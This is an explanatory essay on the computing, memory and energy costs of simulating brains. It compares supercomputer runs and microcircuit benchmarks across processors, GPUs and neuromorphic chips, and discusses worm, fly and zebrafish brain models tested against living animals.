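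Communication between processors slows simulations most when the neuron models are simple. Golosio and colleagues call it the main bottleneck in large networks of point neurons. With compartment models, processors solve many more equations between messages, so a more detailed model may use a larger share of the computer's rated speed and still take much longer to run.

The slowdown also depends on how active the network is, since every extra spike means more messages. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on Fudan's simulator, lists an earlier IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second that neurons fired on average. At 5 spikes per second per neuron, it would run more than 3,000 times slower than real time. Slowdowns from different teams are hard to compare unless the firing rates are similar.

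Better software can recover some of the lost speed. The K team used an open-source simulator called NEST. Its developers later calculated that, for a network of 0.52 billion neurons on JUQUEEN, another supercomputer at Jülich, a new communication algorithm would cut the time needed to simulate one second from 28.5 minutes to 5.2.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's communication demands in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links in a large random network. Multiplying 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS for a brain. The best supercomputer in 2014 reached 23 trillion TEPS, so by this measure its speed was between about a thirtieth of the brain's and slightly more than the brain's.

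The K run suggests that this comparison makes computers look more capable of simulating a brain than they are. With neurons firing 7 times a second, K handled about 30 billion synaptic events per second of real time, several hundred times fewer than the links followed per second in the 2014 benchmark record. The machines and programs differ, but following a link is also simpler than delivering a spike with the right delay and updating a neuron. AI Impacts describes its estimate for the brain as a lower bound on the communication a simulation would need.

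### Memory

A synapse takes up several bytes because the program must store its strength, its delay and the neuron it leads to. Identifying any one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or almost 5 bytes, although a program can use shorter numbers for neurons in the same process. The table shows how many graphics processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each it would take just to store 10^14 synapses.

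| Bytes per synapse | Total memory | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 terabytes | 350 |
| 4 | 400 terabytes | 1,400 |
| 8 | 800 terabytes | 2,800 |
| 24, as for many synapses in the K run | 2,400 terabytes | 8,300 |

If the brain has 10^15 synapses, all these numbers are ten times larger. In practice, Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte processor, or about 25 bytes of memory per synapse. At that density, they would need about 40,000 processors for 10^14 synapses.

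The human-scale runs avoid much of this storage. Fudan's program stores no individual synapses, according to Golosio and colleagues. The LineShine program regenerates synapses as needed. It can do this because a computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number. When a neuron fires, the program can run the formula again to recompute where that neuron's synapses lead, then discard the result.

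An emulation could not use this shortcut, at least not in the same way, because a formula can regenerate only wiring that a formula produced, and the wiring of a scanned brain would come from a microscope. Learning causes a similar problem, because the program has to store the changes that experience makes to synapses. The K team used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that make their targets more likely to fire), partly to allow for such changes. At 24 bytes each, 10^14 synapses would fit in LineShine's total memory but would need twice as much fast memory as it has, so the program would have to fetch many of them from slower chips.

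### Energy

K cost about $10 million a year to operate, according to a news report that AI Impacts quotes. If most of that paid for electricity at around 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the machine drew roughly 10 megawatts. One simulated second then used

10,000,000 watts × 2,400 seconds = 2.4 × 10^10 joules,

or about 6,700 kilowatt-hours. A brain uses 20 joules in a second, about a billion times less. The K network also had only 2 per cent of a brain's neurons. A brain's share of energy for that many neurons is 0.4 joules, which makes the difference about 60 billion.

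Later runs used less energy per synapse. If each of Fudan's 14,012 graphics processors drew 300 watts, together they used about 5 × 10^8 joules per simulated second. That is 25 million times what a brain uses, but about 200 times less per synapse than K used. The comparison favors Fudan because it leaves out cooling and the rest of the machine, and because the two programs did not do the same work at each synapse.

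### Cannell and Byrnes on memory bandwidth

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes disagree about whether the same bottleneck would limit an AGI. Byrnes argued that a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, would probably be enough to run one. The card can do about 10^14 FLOP/s, and he thought the brain's algorithms needed no more than that.

Cannell's objection about tables full of zeros rests on his estimate that at most about a tenth of the possible connections between nearby neurons in the cortex exist. A full table would therefore need 10^15 entries to represent 10^14 synapses. Updating it 100 times a second takes

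10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s,

a thousand times the card's speed.

A program could skip the zeros, but memory bandwidth would then limit its speed. Graphics cards are fastest when they multiply matrices, because they can use each number many times after fetching it. A single brain has only one pattern of activity at a time, so the card would use each synapse's strength only once per fetch. Cannell assumes about one byte of memory traffic per operation. At 10^14 operations a second, the model needs 10^14 bytes a second, and a 4090 delivers 10^12, so bandwidth alone would require 100 cards. Storing the synapses would take about 4,200 cards with 24 gigabytes each, even at one byte per synapse.

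Byrnes answers that an AGI need not store or read one number per synapse. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in a 2022 large language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He thinks that knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits, which implies some 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 graphics card could read all of it 100 times a second, but might not have to, since most of what people know seems to go unused until something reminds them of it.

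Byrnes attributes the surplus of synapses to the fact that they calculate as well as store information. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect edges in its part of the scene, but a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

Cannell objects that the amount of information in a circuit is a poor guide to how large an efficient circuit must be. Compressed data often takes more computation to use. A compact program for drawing a three-dimensional scene may have to read all its stored numbers to compute a single point, while a much larger lookup structure may need to read only a few of its own. On this view, the brain uses so many synapses to save computation and energy. Byrnes doubts this because, by his rough estimate, the language model GPT-3 needs about a tenth as many operations per "thought" as the language areas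 of the cortex. The estimate treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thinking, which is hard to justify. Another commenter objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by supposing that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires.

Byrnes later considered 100 gigabytes instead of 10 and said it made little difference to his view. But 100 gigabytes would not fit on a 24-gigabyte card, and reading it all would take a tenth of a second, so his case would depend more on most of the information staying dormant.

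Cannell's figures are more relevant to an emulation, because an emulation at the level of neurons has to include the synapses even if they store knowledge inefficiently. Even so, his 100 cards are a minimum. Fudan's 14,012 processors ran 120 times too slowly with half as many synapses, so running that simulation at natural speed would take about 1.7 million processors if speed rose in proportion to their number, which it would not. Byrnes's argument applies only to an AGI that runs the cortex's algorithms directly. Nobody has written one yet, so his 10 gigabytes is still a guess.

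### Random and statistical wiring

The K team connected its neurons at random. RIKEN said the run was meant to test the software and the machine, not to provide new insight into the brain. *A Unified Intermediate Representation* also states that its networks are not "anatomical or functional fractions of a human brain", although their neuron counts are round fractions of 86 billion.

Other models use measurements to decide how many connections each region has. The macaque model in the table draws on studies that traced nerve fibres from one area of the cortex to another. Diesmann (2020), who led the K run, explains that the vision-related cortex on one side of a macaque's brain has about a billion neurons, too many for routine simulation, so the model represents each of its 32 areas by a patch of about 100,000 neurons. The model's activity resembles recordings from resting monkeys in several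 respects, and there would be no particular reason to expect this from a purely random network.

The LineShine model takes its wiring from magnetic resonance scans of the human brain, including a type that tracks the direction of nerve fibres. Each point in a scan typically covers tissue a millimetre or more across. A cubic millimetre of brain contains tens of thousands of neurons and roughly 100 million synapses, and the scan shows none of them individually. The program has to generate them so that their totals match the scan.

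Large networks may still be useful to neuroscientists. Diesmann told New Scientist that they can do qualitatively different things from small ones, and Feng and colleagues hope to use theirs to study brain disorders. The runs show that a computer can simulate a spiking network with as many neurons as a human brain, although slowly and with simple neurons. But they test machines and software, and none of them emulates anybody's brain. The LineShine team could change the starting number of its random formula, get a different set of 100 trillion synapses with the same overall statistics, and reasonably call it the same model, whereas rewiring a living person's brain in that way would presumably destroy everything the person had learned.

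## The same circuit on processors, GPUs and brain-like chips

The large runs on K, Fugaku and LineShine used different networks as well as different machines, so they can't show how much the machine affects the resources a simulation needs. Since 2018, research groups have come closer to a controlled experiment by running the same, much smaller network on ordinary processors, GPUs, FPGAs and brain-like chips.

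### The cortical microcircuit

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann designed the network, known as the cortical microcircuit, to represent the cortical tissue beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface. It has 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses. The neurons form four layers, each with excitatory neurons and inhibitory ones, which make their targets less likely to fire. How often each type of neuron connects to each other type is based on measurements from rats and cats, and a program draws the individual connections at random. According to *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021), this is the smallest network in which neurons can have a realistic number of synapses while connecting to only about a tenth of the neurons around them.

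A group that moves the circuit to new hardware first checks that it behaves like a reference simulation by comparing how often and how irregularly neurons fire, and how strongly pairs of neurons are correlated. The group then reports the slowdown and the energy per synaptic event, which is the machine's energy use divided by the number of times a spike reaches a synapse. In ten simulated seconds, the neurons fire about 2.5 million times and each spike reaches about 3,900 synapses, which makes 9.6 billion events. A machine that used 96 joules would have used 10 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per event.

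The same calculation for a human brain gives

20 watts ÷ 10^14 events a second = 2 × 10^-13 joules, or 0.0002 nanojoules.

If the brain has 10^13 to 10^15 events a second, as Carlsmith estimated, the figure could be ten times higher or lower. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.000019 to 0.00076 nanojoules.

Most of the results in the table come from their review. The 2024 result and the last one come from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), and the NeuroRing result comes from *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026). A slowdown below 1 means the circuit ran faster than real time.

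| Year | Host | Slowdown | Nanojoules per event | Multiple of the brain's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 ordinary servers | 2.5 | 9,900 | 50 million |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4,400 | 22 million |
| 2018 | 1 graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 1.8 | 470 | 2.4 million |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 600 | 3 million |
| 2021 | 1 ordinary server | 0.67 | 330 | 1.7 million |
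| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, made of FPGAs | 0.25 | 284 | 1.4 million |
| 2023 | 1 graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 74 | 370,000 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 48 | 240,000 |
| 2024 | 1 FPGA | 0.79 | 21 | 100,000 |
| 2026 | NeuroRing, 2 FPGAs | 0.83 | 73 | 370,000 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 13 | 66,000 |

The fastest host also uses the least energy per event, but that is still about 66,000 times as much as a brain uses. The range from Senk and colleagues gives a ratio between 17,000 and 690,000.

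The energy figures are not strictly comparable, because the groups measured different things. Senk and colleagues recommend measuring at the wall socket, so that the total includes power supplies and cooling. The figure for the IPUs covers only the chips. Counting only the chip lowers the figure for the single FPGA of 2024 from 21 nanojoules to 9. None of the figures includes the energy used to set up the network. Schöfmann and colleagues needed about 130 seconds to build a reusable table that directs spikes to their targets, and then only 40 seconds to simulate 15 minutes of activity.

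### The race to real time

SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, consists of many small, low-power processor cores joined by a network designed to carry spikes. When Sacha van Albada and her collaborators first ran the microcircuit on it in 2018, the simulation was 20 times slower than real time and no more energy-efficient than on ordinary hardware. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* gives 5.9 microjoules per event for SpiNNaker and 5.8 for a cluster of servers at its most efficient setting, though Senk and colleagues later listed 4.4 for SpiNNaker. On simpler networks, SpiNNaker had needed only 0.02 to 0.11 microjoules per event.

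SpiNNaker's designers had planned for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly. The first version of the program allowed each core 400,000 clock cycles per step, which takes 2 milliseconds. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) describes the first real-time run of the microcircuit on any machine. The programmers had divided the processing of spikes among more cores and chosen starting voltages that avoided a burst of spikes in the first step. The energy per event fell about sevenfold on the same type of chip.

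Two years later, in 2021, two kinds of ordinary hardware ran the circuit faster than real time: a graphics processor and a single server with 128 processor cores. Kurth and colleagues ran NEST on the server, the general-purpose simulator the K team had used, and did not tailor it to this network. The server used about half as much energy per event as SpiNNaker.

SpiNNaker's design was better than this comparison suggests, because it kept up with chips made by a much newer manufacturing process. The industry labels SpiNNaker's process 130 nanometres and the server's 7 nanometres. Halving the width of a transistor lets about four times as many fit on a chip, and Senk and colleagues found that the slowdown on ordinary processors and graphics processors has fallen roughly in proportion to the square of the process size.

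The RTX 4090 in the table is the graphics card that Byrnes thought could probably run an AGI. It simulated the microcircuit almost four times faster than real time, or about 3.5 billion synaptic events a second. At that rate, 10^14 events a second would take about 28,000 cards, even if communication between them took no time. Cannell's minimum, calculated from memory bandwidth, was 100 cards. A larger network might use each card more fully, because a fixed delay in starting the calculations takes up part of every time step. But the test suggests that Cannell's minimum was far too low for a network simulated neuron by neuron.

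### How brain-like chips reduce the mismatch

A synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so a brain does not have to fetch the strength from elsewhere. Neuromorphic chips approximate this by giving each small processor its own memory. The processors communicate through short messages that represent spikes, and many of these chips do not run on a single clock.

The 2026 record shows how much local memory can help. Graphcore's IPU is a commercial AI chip with 1,472 cores. Each core has 624 kilobytes of its own memory and can access any part of it in six clock cycles. Schöfmann and colleagues divided the neurons into 16 source groups and 368 target groups, and gave each of their 5,888 cores the synapses from one source group to one target group. At each time step, each source group sends a single list of its spiking neurons to one core in every target group. That core looks up the synapses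 and adds their strengths to the inputs of the receiving neurons, in a slot that depends on the delay. The 16 cores of each target group then add up their results. This replaces many small messages and scattered memory requests with a few orderly transfers.

At 22.7 times natural speed, the program has 4.4 microseconds for each step. A message on an older supercomputer network takes about 5 microseconds, so a cluster with such links could not exchange spikes in time. Distance also matters within the Graphcore machine, where the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time when Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four.

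Computing only when a spike arrives saves a great deal of work by skipping idle synapses, but ordinary simulators such as NEST skip them too. A chip could also wait until a neuron's next input to update it, then calculate how far its voltage had decayed. But neurons in the microcircuit would hardly ever be idle. Each has about 3,880 synapses, which carry an average of 3.2 spikes a second apiece, so it receives about 12,000 spikes a second, or more than one per time step.

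Separate clocks save energy mainly when activity is uneven. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes SpiNNaker's successor, in which each of 152 cores can sleep, run slowly at low voltage or run fast at a higher one. In a test of hand-gesture recognition, each core switched to the fast setting only when many spikes had arrived. The chip used 28 per cent less energy than when every core always ran fast. A timer still wakes all the cores together at the start of each time step.

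The IPU has neither of these other features, since it updates every neuron at every step and its cores wait for one another after each operation. For this circuit, keeping memory beside computation seems to matter more than imitating the brain in other ways. The FPGA version of the 6502 processor gained its speed in a similar way.

### What these chips give up

The closest imitation of neurons in silicon is BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, which has a separate analogue circuit for each neuron. Voltages in these circuits rise and fall as they would in a cell, but 10,000 times faster, and each synaptic event uses at most 12 nanojoules. However, the wafer has only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of the number in the microcircuit. Users had to shrink the network and change the equations for the synapses, so Senk and colleagues left the result out of their comparison.

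Other designs restrict the model in different ways. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth limit the precision of synaptic strengths, the range of delays and the behaviour of the neurons. The original SpiNNaker has no floating-point hardware. Programmers often have to regenerate an FPGA's circuit to change the neuron model, but they can change the model on an IPU in seconds.

Storing synaptic strengths less precisely may do no harm. Schöfmann and colleagues used 16 bits instead of 32, and the microcircuit still passed its tests. But those tests are poor at detecting errors in individual synapses. Senk and colleagues cite a study that replaced all the varied strengths with average values, and the measured correlations between neurons stayed the same. An emulation would need a stricter test because it has to reproduce particular synapses. The microcircuit's synapses also never change, and Senk and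 colleagues expect that adding learning would slow the simulations.

Moving data on and off a brain-like chip can cancel much of its benefit. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that SpiNNaker2 ran each step of a small network 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or graphics card, but used 10 to 100 times more energy to load and retrieve the data. The program for the conventional machines was less carefully tuned to its hardware, so the speed advantage over well-tuned code could be smaller. The energy used for loading would matter less in a long simulation than in a short one.

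### Stated capacity and actual runs

Scholze and colleagues say that SpiNNaker2 chips can form machines of up to 10 million cores. A single chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons, so a machine of that size could simulate about 10 billion, more than a tenth of the number in a human brain. But each core has only 128 kilobytes of memory, or 128 bytes per neuron at 1,024 neurons per core. Even if a synapse took one byte and the core stored nothing else, each neuron could have only 128 synapses, while a cortical neuron has thousands. Each chip can also have external memory, but the software for spiking networks does not support it yet.

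To demonstrate the chip, Scholze and colleagues ran a spiking network of 7,859 neurons on 57 cores. They could test it on only one second of each gesture because the software could not store more spikes. The microcircuit also ran on a much smaller system than the largest original SpiNNaker machine, which has over a million cores. The 12 boards it ran on contain about 10,000.

Intel's Hala Point, built from Loihi 2 chips, and DeepSouth, an FPGA machine at Western Sydney University, are two other large neuromorphic systems. The list of microcircuit results that Schöfmann and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't include either of them or SpiNNaker2. On a much smaller scale, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes models of parts of a worm's nervous system that used substantially less energy on Loihi 2 than on a conventional simulator.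 As the models grew, the connections used up the chip's resources faster than the neurons did. If that holds for larger brains, a machine won't be able to simulate a brain as large as its neuron capacity suggests.

### Cannell on the brain's efficiency

Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency, and that any AGI cheap enough to matter will need brain-like hardware. He starts with the energy needed to move information. A computer with separate memory has to move the strength of every synapse it uses across the chip, while a brain moves only the output of each neuron. Since a neuron has around 10,000 synapses, Cannell estimates that the brain has an advantage of about 10,000 to 1.

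He concludes that engineers will have made most of the possible improvements in hardware by the time they match the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, AI could keep getting cheaper for decades after reaching human level.

The brain uses 0.2 picojoules per synaptic event, about 70 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature. Cannell claims that reliable signalling over a distance needs much more energy than this minimum, and that the energy needed grows in proportion to the length of the wire. Some readers with a background in physics doubted his formula. One pointed out that ordinary Ethernet cables seem to carry data using less energy per metre than the formula's minimum. If the formula overstates the energy needed to move data, the brain may be further from the true limit than he thinks.

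Even if Cannell is right about the brain, being efficient at one thing does not make it efficient at everything people want from intelligence. One critic gave the example of birds, which fly a long way on few calories, while an aeroplane wastes more energy but runs on cheap fuel and flies much faster. A computer might likewise use an algorithm that no brain could. Suppose recognising an image took few operations in total but 1,000 steps in sequence. Neurons need about a millisecond per step, so a brain would take about a second to recognise the image, while a processor could do it almost at once. Cannell replies that parallel methods with local memory usually save energy because they move data over shorter distances. That may well be true for vision, but it is hard to know whether it holds for all the reasoning an AGI would do.

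Byrnes thinks the energy hardly matters. If a chip needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain, electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost

20 watts × 1,000 = 20 kilowatts, or $2 an hour,

which is less than the minimum wage where he lives. Cannell agrees that a thousandfold penalty would not prevent AGI and that a billionfold one would.

The microcircuit results fall between these two figures. At 66,000 times the brain's energy, simulating 10^14 synaptic events a second would take 1.3 megawatts and cost about $130 an hour, which is too expensive for most jobs but affordable for some. The $130 is a minimum because it leaves out cooling, hardware, and communication across a machine large enough to simulate a whole brain. Four IPUs hold 300 million synapses, so 10^14 synapses would need about 1.3 million IPUs.

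Cannell proposed a way to reduce the penalty on graphics processors. About 1,000 of them could run 1,000 copies of the same brain-sized network at once, so that every copy could use each synaptic strength fetched from memory. He estimated that each copy would need one kilowatt, or 50 times a brain's power. This would suit an AGI that many people use at the same time. It would not help with running a single emulation, and it would work less well if the copies learned different things, because their synaptic strengths would then differ.

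## Brain models tested against living animals

The tests of the cortical microcircuit showed that different machines produced results that agreed, but did not show that the model behaves like living cortex. Researchers have to compare models with animals to find out which details a model can leave out, and they have tried this with worms, flies, fish and rodents.

### Criteria for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the brain it represents. This definition depends only on the number of neurons, so Fudan's network of 86 billion neurons meets it even though its synapses don't match those of any real person. Most models that start from animal data fall far short of 90 per cent.

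| Model | Neurons in the model | Share of the total | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (BAAIWorm, 2024) | 136 | 45% | Connectome, with fitted strengths |
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | 127,400 | 91% | Connectome |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2020 | 52,000 | Less than 0.1% | Inferred from samples |
| Rat cortex (Blue Brain's largest) | 4.2 million | About 2% | Inferred from samples |

The fly model barely passes. If the total included the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, the share would fall to 83 per cent.

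Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must contain to count as an emulation. They grade models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, how connections change, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. They measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the animal, so a model could qualify as an emulation and still match the animal poorly.

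Schons, a co-author of that report, has stricter-sounding requirements for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation: a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, a variety of neural and non-neural cells, connections that grow and disappear, multi-compartment neurons, interacting neuromodulators, timing to the millisecond and a virtual body. Lists like this settle by definition some of what the experiments are supposed to discover. A point-neuron model that reproduced everything a fly does would still fail Schons's test, because it lacks multi-compartment neurons.

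The 2025 report has a separate scale for behaviour, which runs from simple reflexes to the full range of what an animal does. A model at the top of the scale would respond correctly to situations unlike any its builders had used to adjust it, and keep learning for years.

### The worm

Researchers have not been able to build a working emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* from its 1986 wiring diagram alone. The worm ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons and they are nearly the same in every individual.

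One reason is that most of the worm's neurons do not spike. Their voltages rise and fall gradually, so a neuron's effect on its neighbours depends on the electrical properties of its membrane, which the wiring diagram does not show. To measure them, an experimenter has to dissect a worm and attach a fine glass electrode to one cell at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, filled the gaps with values from related channels in other species.

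The diagram also combines data from images of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps of individual worms suggest that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Worms with different wiring all crawl and find food, so many of these differences must be harmless, but modellers do not know which ones.

Many of the worm's signals bypass synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and some of them drift to neurons that have no synapse with the sender. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate chosen neurons in modified worms, a method called optogenetics, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Across the 23,433 pairs of neurons they tested, signals often did not flow as expected from the anatomy, and they traced much of the discrepancy to signalling outside synapses. None of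 the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in 2025 included neuropeptides.

OpenWorm's model can crawl in a basic way, but signals pass only from its neurons to its muscles, with no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds that feedback. They divided each of its 136 neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of these neurons against electrode recordings and estimated the others' parameters from groups of neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the neurons' activity resembled those in living worms. With a simulated body of 96 muscles, the model zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a worm does. Deleting the synapses or the neurons' branches stops it from moving forward properly.

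This is a level 5 model, more detailed than any whole-brain model of a fly, and it reproduces one kind of behaviour. Its success is hard to interpret because the optimisation program was not required to match what biologists know about which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. It may have found synapses that produce the right movement through a mechanism the real animal does not use.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks predict the worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. For one type of network, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because no part of the network corresponds to a particular neuron's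 channels or synapses.

The recordings are limited. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in about 60 freely moving worms, but for only 16 minutes per worm and at fewer than two frames a second.

### The fly's feeding and grooming circuits

The best test so far of a simple model on real wiring comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). Its fruit fly model gives all 127,400 neurons the same electrical properties and ignores their shapes. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 and leaks with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When a spike arrives, the receiving neuron's input rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from the sender, or falls by that amount if the sender is inhibitory. This input then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A spike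 from an excitatory neuron raises the voltage by at most about 0.044 millivolts per synapse, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 synapses are active at once.

The number of synapses came from the connectome, and software had predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Most of the other values came from earlier fly research. The modellers adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, which they found by trial and error according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

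A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to several motor neurons of the proboscis, including MN9, which lifts the tube's largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits how real flies bend the proboscis toward food.

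The modellers then shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections. Sugar neurons firing 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled wiring. This control shows that the result depended on the fly's actual connections and not just on the size of the network.

Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on living flies. They used optogenetics to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types for which it predicted none, 4 moved the proboscis anyway. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which may be the source of the "95% accuracy" in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. But most of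 the types tested did not move the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. A fairer measure of the model's skill is that it correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that caused movement.

Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Surprisingly, the model predicted that these neurons suppress MN9, but not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

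The model did equally well on a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect to a neuron in this circuit called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel most of the second group's effect, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

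The model was right on 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, or 84 per cent if the 106 activation tests are excluded. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron has no activity to suppress unless the experimenter supplies some. This probably explains why the model missed a neuron type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed on a neuron type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so Usnea may depend on chemical signals that the model lacks.

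All these tests check whether a neuron takes part in a behaviour. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and they warn that precise timing may also be wrong. The model leaves out gap junctions, learning, and internal states such as hunger.

### The fly's visual system

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion as a network of tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types. They took the connections between cells from the connectome, then trained the network to detect motion, which set the values that the connectome could not supply. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical account of the 2026 claims about flies, the network's activity matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments.

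The success is impressive because the modellers had not trained the network on those recordings. However, their method requires knowing what task the cells perform. Researchers are confident that these cells detect motion, but would struggle to name a single task for most other parts of a brain. The network also had 734 adjustable parameters, compared with one in Shiu's model, so it is weaker evidence that wiring alone is enough.

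### A fly brain in a virtual body

Eon's virtual fly used Shiu's model as its brain. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal", but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account of how it works.

The simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust on the antennae activates the touch-sensing neurons of the grooming circuit, and sugar activates taste neurons. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The program reads only a handful. One sets the walking speed, two others steer, and MN9 triggers feeding. Software that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies turns the speed and steering commands into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand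 how strongly each neuron affects the body. They also connected Lappalainen's visual model, but its activity had little effect on what the fly did.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the whole brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lifelike walk proves little about the brain model behind it. The team connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network read the worm's motor neurons and controlled 42 motors in the fly's legs. The team trained only this network, teaching it to copy the movements of real flies. The body walked very realistically, although a worm has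 no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

Eon says it set the link between brain and body by hand, so the sphinx experiment does not reproduce its method. But the experiment shows that natural-looking movement is weak evidence about the brain model behind it. Eon's demonstration needs the control that Shiu and colleagues ran in 2024, which replaced the real wiring with scrambled wiring. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, told the same publication it was fair to say that the model was not a full copy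 of a fly.

The new connectome of a male fly includes the nerve cord, which could eventually replace the borrowed walking software. By September 2026 hobbyists had used it in demonstrations of flies that appeared to play video games. One seemed to play *Beat Saber*, in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its creator said he had overtrained it on one piece of music and that it made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault looked at the code for several of these projects and found that many train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and that the connectome then contributes little. In his view, a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is an unsolved research problem.

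### The zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, so microscopes can record activity in around 80 per cent of its brain at once, more than in any other animal. Its neurons also spike, as human neurons do.

In 2025, Lueckmann and colleagues used such recordings to create ZAPBench, a public test of brain models. It contains the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larva during a series of behavioural tasks. A program receives a stretch of past activity and must predict what comes next. The first programs tested included standard forecasting programs, which treat each neuron's activity as a series of numbers, and others that treat the whole recording as a three-dimensional video.

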